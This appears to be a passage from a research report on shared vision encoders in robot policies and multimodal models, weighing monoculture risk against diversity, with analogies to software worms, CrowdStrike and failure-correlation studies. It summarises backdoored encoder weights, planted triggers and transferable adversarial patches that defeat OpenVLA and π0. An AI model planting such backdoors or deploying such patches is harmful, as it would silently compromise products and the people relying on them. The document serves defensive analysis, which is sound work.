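A crafted image can harm copies of an encoder that are already in use, but a backdoor or a repair reaches only the products whose developers install the changed weights. Publishing a hardened CLIP does not protect a robot or phone app that still contains the old one. If installation software fetches an encoder by name without specifying a version, a product could receive changed weights automatically, whether they contain a repair or a backdoor.

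What a developer has to do depends on how the product uses the encoder:

- **Frozen encoder.** The developer can swap in a version such as FARE, whose features stay close to the original's, and then check clean performance. With a version that changes the features more, the projector may need retraining.
- **Fine-tuned encoder.** The developer can add an update like SN-TRV's only if it comes from a model with the same architecture and starting weights. Otherwise, the developer has to harden the encoder again or restart fine-tuning from a hardened one.
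- **Encoder behind an online service.** The provider can replace its own copy and protect all its users at once. Users who receive only answers cannot make the change themselves.

For fine-tuned encoders, attacks can therefore spread further than repairs. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues found that patches computed on OpenVLA-OFT also harmed π0. Zhang and colleagues had to build separate updates for the two policies because their encoder weights do not correspond. SigLIP's publisher could not repair both with one file, even though both policies started from SigLIP.

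### Adding a second encoder

A developer might also try to avoid shared failures by combining encoders of different origins. OpenVLA already combines SigLIP and DINOv2, yet the EDPA patch reduced its success to zero in tests by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The attack optimised the patch on features from both encoders together, so these results apply to an attacker who knows about both.

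OpenVLA-OFT also has two encoders, and in the table above it did worse under attack than π0, which has one. Both policies received two attacked camera images. They differ in their language models, action heads and training, so the second encoder may not be why OpenVLA-OFT did worse, but it did not provide much protection.

A fair test of whether a second encoder protects a policy would compare two policies that are identical except that only one has a second encoder. It would attack them with one patch computed on the first encoder alone and another computed on both. None of the robot experiments described here makes that comparison. A second encoder might still force an attacker who knows about both encoders to use a larger patch.

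The choice of encoders would matter too. Ordinary CLIP and FARE would make a poor pair, because the perturbations Mei and colleagues computed on FARE more than halved LLaVA's captioning score whichever of the two encoders it used.

Diversity should be more useful against backdoors. A trigger planted in one encoder has no special effect on another, so an attacker would have to compromise two downloads to affect both. If only one were compromised, the language model would still receive its misleading features alongside correct ones from the other. Liu and Zhang's experiments used one encoder per VLM, so they don't show which features the model would follow.

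## Records and measurements of monoculture in software and machine learning

Security specialists have long argued over whether it is safer to use several computer designs or to protect one design well. Developers who reuse vision encoders face the same choice. In software, a monoculture is a population of machines that run the same software and so share its flaws. Other researchers have measured how often separately built programs, or machine-learning models with common components, fail on the same inputs.

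### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered national infrastructure. It cited one estimate that Windows had more than 97 per cent of the market. Two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), Nimda and Slammer, had recently spread very fast because the next computer was very likely to run software they could infect. The paper called this a cascade failure.

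Their main technical point was that redundancy and diversity protect against different kinds of failure. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks at random, but not if a worm can infect both. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 per cent of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Nine of the fourteen encoders in the earlier table descend from the first SigLIP. That share would exceed a similar cap, although the table counts models, not machines in use.

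The trade association that published the paper had opposed Microsoft during the US antitrust case, but said the seven specialists had reached their conclusions independently. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the paper appeared.

Critics objected first to the cost of diversity. In *Monoculture* (2003), which printed Geer's and Aucsmith's views together, Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could then ground every aircraft. He added that computers with the same operating system still differ in their defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software.

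Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still called monoculture dangerous but noted that the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He attributed the worm's limited spread to differences in networks, settings and protective software. He also argued that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two, and that two systems provide little more diversity than one.

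Schneier went further and wrote that a mixed network is less secure, because an attacker can enter through any of its components. Whether this holds depends on how many components the attacker needs to compromise. Suppose a company runs half its robots on one encoder and half on another, and each encoder has an independent 10 per cent chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. Using two encoders instead of one raises the chance that at least some robots fail during the year from 10 to 19 per cent, but lowers the chance that all of them fail from 10 to 1 per cent. Diversity therefore makes sense if the company mainly needs some robots to keep working, but not if one compromised robot can do unacceptable damage.

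A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to give its desktop computers almost identical software, reached a similar compromise. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the advice of the invited experts. They said that a monoculture helps against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can prepare one safe configuration for everyone, but makes attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself more damaging.

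The workshop recommended going ahead with the standard desktop and adding automated diversity, which randomly alters each copy of a program without changing what it does. For example, Windows Vista could store parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different machines, so an attack written for one layout would usually fail on another. The workshop's organisers, Birman and Schneider, call this combination of monoculture and automated diversity "a very sensible defense" in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009).

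### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally distributed a faulty update to its Falcon software, which many large organisations run on their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the organisations that lost service included airlines, hospitals and banks.

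The failure is good evidence that one component can stop many separately managed systems at once. It also supports the objection that market share alone is a poor measure of concentration, because a component with a small share can do great harm if many people depend on the organisations that use it. Schneier's argument about differences between machines is less reassuring here, because the affected organisations had different networks and settings, yet their computers all accepted the same file.

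The incident is more like a faulty or backdoored encoder update that many products install automatically than like a crafted image, which changes no software.

### How a common cause changes joint failure

Suppose two agents each fail on 5 per cent of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Now suppose that some inputs, such as a type of image that a shared encoder misreads, make both agents fail, and that these are 2.5 per cent of the total. Each agent still fails on 5 per cent overall, so its failure rate r on the remaining inputs must satisfy

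0.025 + 0.975r = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 0.0256. If those remaining failures are independent, the joint failure rate is

0.025 + 0.975r² ≈ 0.0256

or about 2.56 per cent, roughly ten times higher than before. Neither agent has become less accurate, so a developer who tests them one at a time would not notice the difference. The common cause matters even more when there are more agents:

| Number of agents | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause | Ratio |
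|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.56% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.50% | 200 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.50% | 80,000 |

Each added agent makes joint failure 20 times rarer if failures are independent, but with the common cause, a third agent barely helps and further ones are almost useless.

These figures describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose inputs that trigger the common cause. If the attack transfers reliably, both agents could fail on nearly every image the attacker supplies, even if such images are very rare in ordinary use.

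A common weakness also lets an attacker spread the cost of developing an attack over more targets. Suppose an attack costs £1,000 to develop and earns £10 from each agent it fools. It would lose £500 if it worked only on one company's 50 agents, but make a profit of £4,000 if it worked on 500 agents from several companies.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner is still uncertain about when and how an attack will happen. They accept one important difference from accidents. Attackers may exploit a newly discovered flaw intensively until someone fixes it, in which case a failure rate measured before the discovery would be far too low.

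### Failures of separately written programs

Failures can remain correlated even after a common component is removed. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

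Littlewood and Strigini describe strong correlations as the usual result of such experiments, but they also report that combinations of versions were, on average, much more reliable than single versions. Building versions separately was worthwhile, although it improved reliability by less than would be predicted by assuming independence.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails at random on half of those and none of the others. Each program's failure rate is 5 per cent, as before, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, of all inputs. That is almost the same as the joint rate with the common cause, although these programs share no code.

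A high rate of joint failure is therefore not enough to show that a shared component is responsible. Likewise, vision encoders with similar features could fail together even if they share no weights.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to make failures coincide less often. Developers can keep the teams building each version apart, which at best makes the versions fail independently. They can also require the teams to use different methods, which in theory can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. If they know where one version is weak, they can choose another that is strong there.

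Training a second SigLIP from a new random start would be like keeping the teams apart. Choosing an encoder with different training data and a different objective would be closer to requiring them to use different methods. The most targeted approach would be to find out which attacks defeat the first encoder and choose a second that resists them.

### Harm from a shared algorithm in normal use

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without an attack or unusual event. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The evaluators judge independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each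 hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

The proof requires two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either list is, on average, better than the person second on that list.
2. The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the firm that chose first had a less accurate ranking, because a strong candidate is more likely to remain.

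Suppose the rival firm uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator, then by the first condition a firm does better with its own evaluator, who provides an independent opinion when the rival has taken the first choice. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. The two options are equally good at some accuracy between these extremes.

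At that accuracy, the second condition implies that a firm with its own evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm's best choice is to use it, whatever the other does. Together they then hire worse people than they would have with their own, less accurate evaluators.

The result depends on competition for a limited supply. It could matter for shopping agents trying to buy the same scarce item, but not for two robots picking up different objects, because neither leaves the other with worse options. The result also assumes that users of the algorithm receive exactly the same ranking, and it does not estimate the size of the loss in practice.

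It is therefore weak evidence about crafted images, but it is relevant to how developers choose encoders. Each developer may sensibly pick the encoder with the best benchmark scores, but if they all pick the same one, the result may not be good for them as a group.

### Measuring whether systems fail on the same inputs

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned with people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant rejected by every company's software. They proposed a measure of this, which they call outcome homogenisation:

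H = (observed rate at which all systems fail) / (product of their separate failure rates)

If failures are independent, H is expected to be 1, and a higher value means that failures coincide more often. In the example of two agents with a common cause, H is 2.56/0.25, or about 10.

The highest possible value of H depends on how often the systems fail. If two agents always fail together, H is 20 when each fails 5 per cent of the time but only 2 when each fails half the time. If an attack makes both fail every time, H on the attacked images is 1, because independent agents with the same failure rates would also always fail together. Anyone who uses H to study attacks should therefore also report the joint failure rate and include ordinary images in the calculation.

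Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data, using records such as credit histories and US census responses. They trained models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on records from separate groups drawn from the same population. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often but barely changed the models' accuracy. There were exceptions, and the increase in shared failures shrank as the training sets grew.

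They then tested a shared vision encoder, CLIP's ViT-B/16. The two tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers built models for each task in three ways:

- They froze CLIP and trained only a simple classifier on its features.
- They fine-tuned CLIP separately for each task.
- They trained a network of the same design from random starting weights, using only the celebrity photographs.

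They repeated each method five times. The models trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by those with frozen CLIP and then those with fine-tuned CLIP. If sharing components makes failures coincide, the models with frozen CLIP should have had the highest H and the models trained from scratch the lowest.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the CLIP-based models from doing so. If they are right, sharing an encoder may sometimes make models less likely to fail together than training each from scratch on the same small dataset.

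As predicted, frozen copies of CLIP failed together more often than fine-tuned ones. But a similar experiment with the language model RoBERTa suggests that the number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how often models fail together. One method left 99.92 per cent of the original weights unchanged, yet its H was about the same as for fine-tuning every weight.

The experiment is good evidence that sharing an encoder does not always make failures coincide more. It did not test the most relevant alternative here, building one system on CLIP and another on a different large encoder. It also measured only ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs. Sharing an encoder could make such mistakes coincide less often and still let an attacker cause many failures at once.

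### Limits on removing a shared blind spot

Bommasani and colleagues measured joint failure in existing models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether and when a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Their work is mathematical and includes no experiments.

They distinguish failures caused by the data from failures caused by randomness in training. If the data contain no examples of an unusual type of case, every model trained on them may get such cases wrong. If one case in 1,000 is of this type, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Reducing that chance below 1 per cent takes about 4,600 cases. Training more models on the original sample cannot supply the missing information.

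Failures caused by randomness are easier to deal with. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that gets a particular input wrong. Let ρ limit how often two models trained with the same random seed, but on different samples of data, disagree about that input. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training samples, the chance that k models trained with fresh seeds all fail is at most

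(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, this gives (0.2 + 0.1)³, or 2.7 per cent, for at least 90 per cent of samples. Three models trained on separate samples would all fail 0.1 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data where available, unless the developer needs this stability for other reasons.

They also note that splitting a fixed amount of data between two models can make joint failure rarer than training one model on all of it and using that model twice. This gives developers a reason to accept slightly less accurate models if joint failure would be very harmful.

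An appendix applies the same reasoning to a shared pretrained component, such as a vision encoder. Let q_B be the chance that a model built on encoder B gets a particular image wrong, and let E be the average over the encoders that training might have produced. If the models' later training is independent, then

E[q_Bᵏ] ≥ (E[q_B])ᵏ

The left side is the joint failure rate of k models with one shared encoder, and the right side is the rate with k separately trained encoders. Suppose models built on half the possible encoders fail on an image 10 per cent of the time, and models built on the other half never fail on it. Two models that share an encoder then both fail 0.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.25 per cent if each has its own.

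The inequality also makes the disagreement between the shared-weights and similar-features accounts more precise. Giving each model its own encoder removes much of the joint failure if encoders differ widely in which images they misread. It does not help with a given image if every encoder trained on similar data is equally likely to misread it, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. The inequality alone does not show which case applies to SigLIP or CLIP.

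The model also does not account for an attacker. An attacker who knows the shared encoder can search for an image on which q_B is close to 1. Adding more models built on that encoder then hardly reduces the chance that they all fail. Separate encoders would help only to the extent that the same image does not make them fail too.

### How well the software analogy fits vision encoders

A vision encoder is more like a reused software library than an operating system, because people who use a product may not know the encoder is in it. Slashdot reports that Geer later shifted his focus from Windows to widely reused packages such as OpenSSL, the encryption software in which researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014.

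**Exact copies and variants.** Agents that share a frozen encoder are the closest match to computers running identical software. Fine-tuned encoders differ from each other, but these differences may protect them less than automated diversity protects software. According to Schneider's workshop report, many software attacks depend on low-level details that a small random change can disrupt. A crafted image can still work after larger changes to the encoder. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an encoder remained a very effective surrogate for a related encoder even after further training on a different task.

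Variation may still limit the damage. In software, automated diversity often turns an attempt to take control into a crash. Variation among encoders could similarly turn a targeted attack into a simple error. This would do more to prevent a manipulated purchase than to keep a factory robot from stopping.

The worms that worried Geer and colleagues turned each infected computer into a new attacker. A robot that misreads a crafted image on a tablecloth does not copy the image to other systems. The image has to reach them by some other route, so an attack will usually spread more slowly than a worm. Agents that repost images or send them to other agents could be an exception.

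**Patching.** Even in software, a repair can take a long time to reach users. The patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck. Geer and colleagues explain that many home users did not know how to install patches, while operators of critical systems were reluctant to change software that had to keep working. Robot operators might be similarly reluctant to change an encoder, because they would have to test the whole policy again.

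Programmers can often fix a software flaw without changing how the program handles ordinary input, but hardening a vision encoder only partly fixes the vulnerability and usually lowers the encoder's accuracy.

Schneier lists new antivirus signatures, which are patterns for recognising a known attack, as one reason worms do not infect everyone. Signature detection could also work against a universal perturbation or a printed patch, because the same pattern appears each time. It would be much less useful against attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image.

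Encoder failures may also be harder to notice. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious within minutes because the computers stopped working. An agent that misreads a product photograph may buy the wrong item, and its owner could mistake this for an ordinary error. Separate companies would each see a few odd purchases and might not realise they had a common cause.

Schneier points out that some standardisation in software is unavoidable because computers need common protocols and file formats to communicate. But two agents can exchange messages and read the same web page with different vision encoders, so users gain nothing directly from sharing one. Geer and colleagues also blamed the Windows monoculture on the difficulty of leaving Windows, but a large developer can change its encoder without asking users to change anything, although the change takes training and testing. Google replaced SigLIP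 with new encoders between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

The best argument for a monoculture is that many users can share the cost of protecting it. If 100 companies each spent £50,000 hardening their own encoder, they would spend £5 million in total. If they instead shared one encoder, they could spend £1 million together and have specialists test it far more thoroughly than any of them could alone.

The repair mainly helps companies that keep the encoder frozen. Those that have fine-tuned it may be unable to install the repair, so they have some of the risks of a monoculture without its main advantage. A publisher could reduce this problem by hardening the encoder before its first release, so that later versions start from the stronger weights, but fine-tuning might weaken the protection.

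Slammer and Nimda attacked computers in everyday use, whereas the attacks on web agents and robot policies described earlier were all research experiments, mostly in simulators or on test websites. These experiments show that some such attacks are technically possible, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts them against deployed products. That frequency would be hard to determine even after incidents, because an investigator would need the original image and the exact encoder weights to show that the encoder was the cause.
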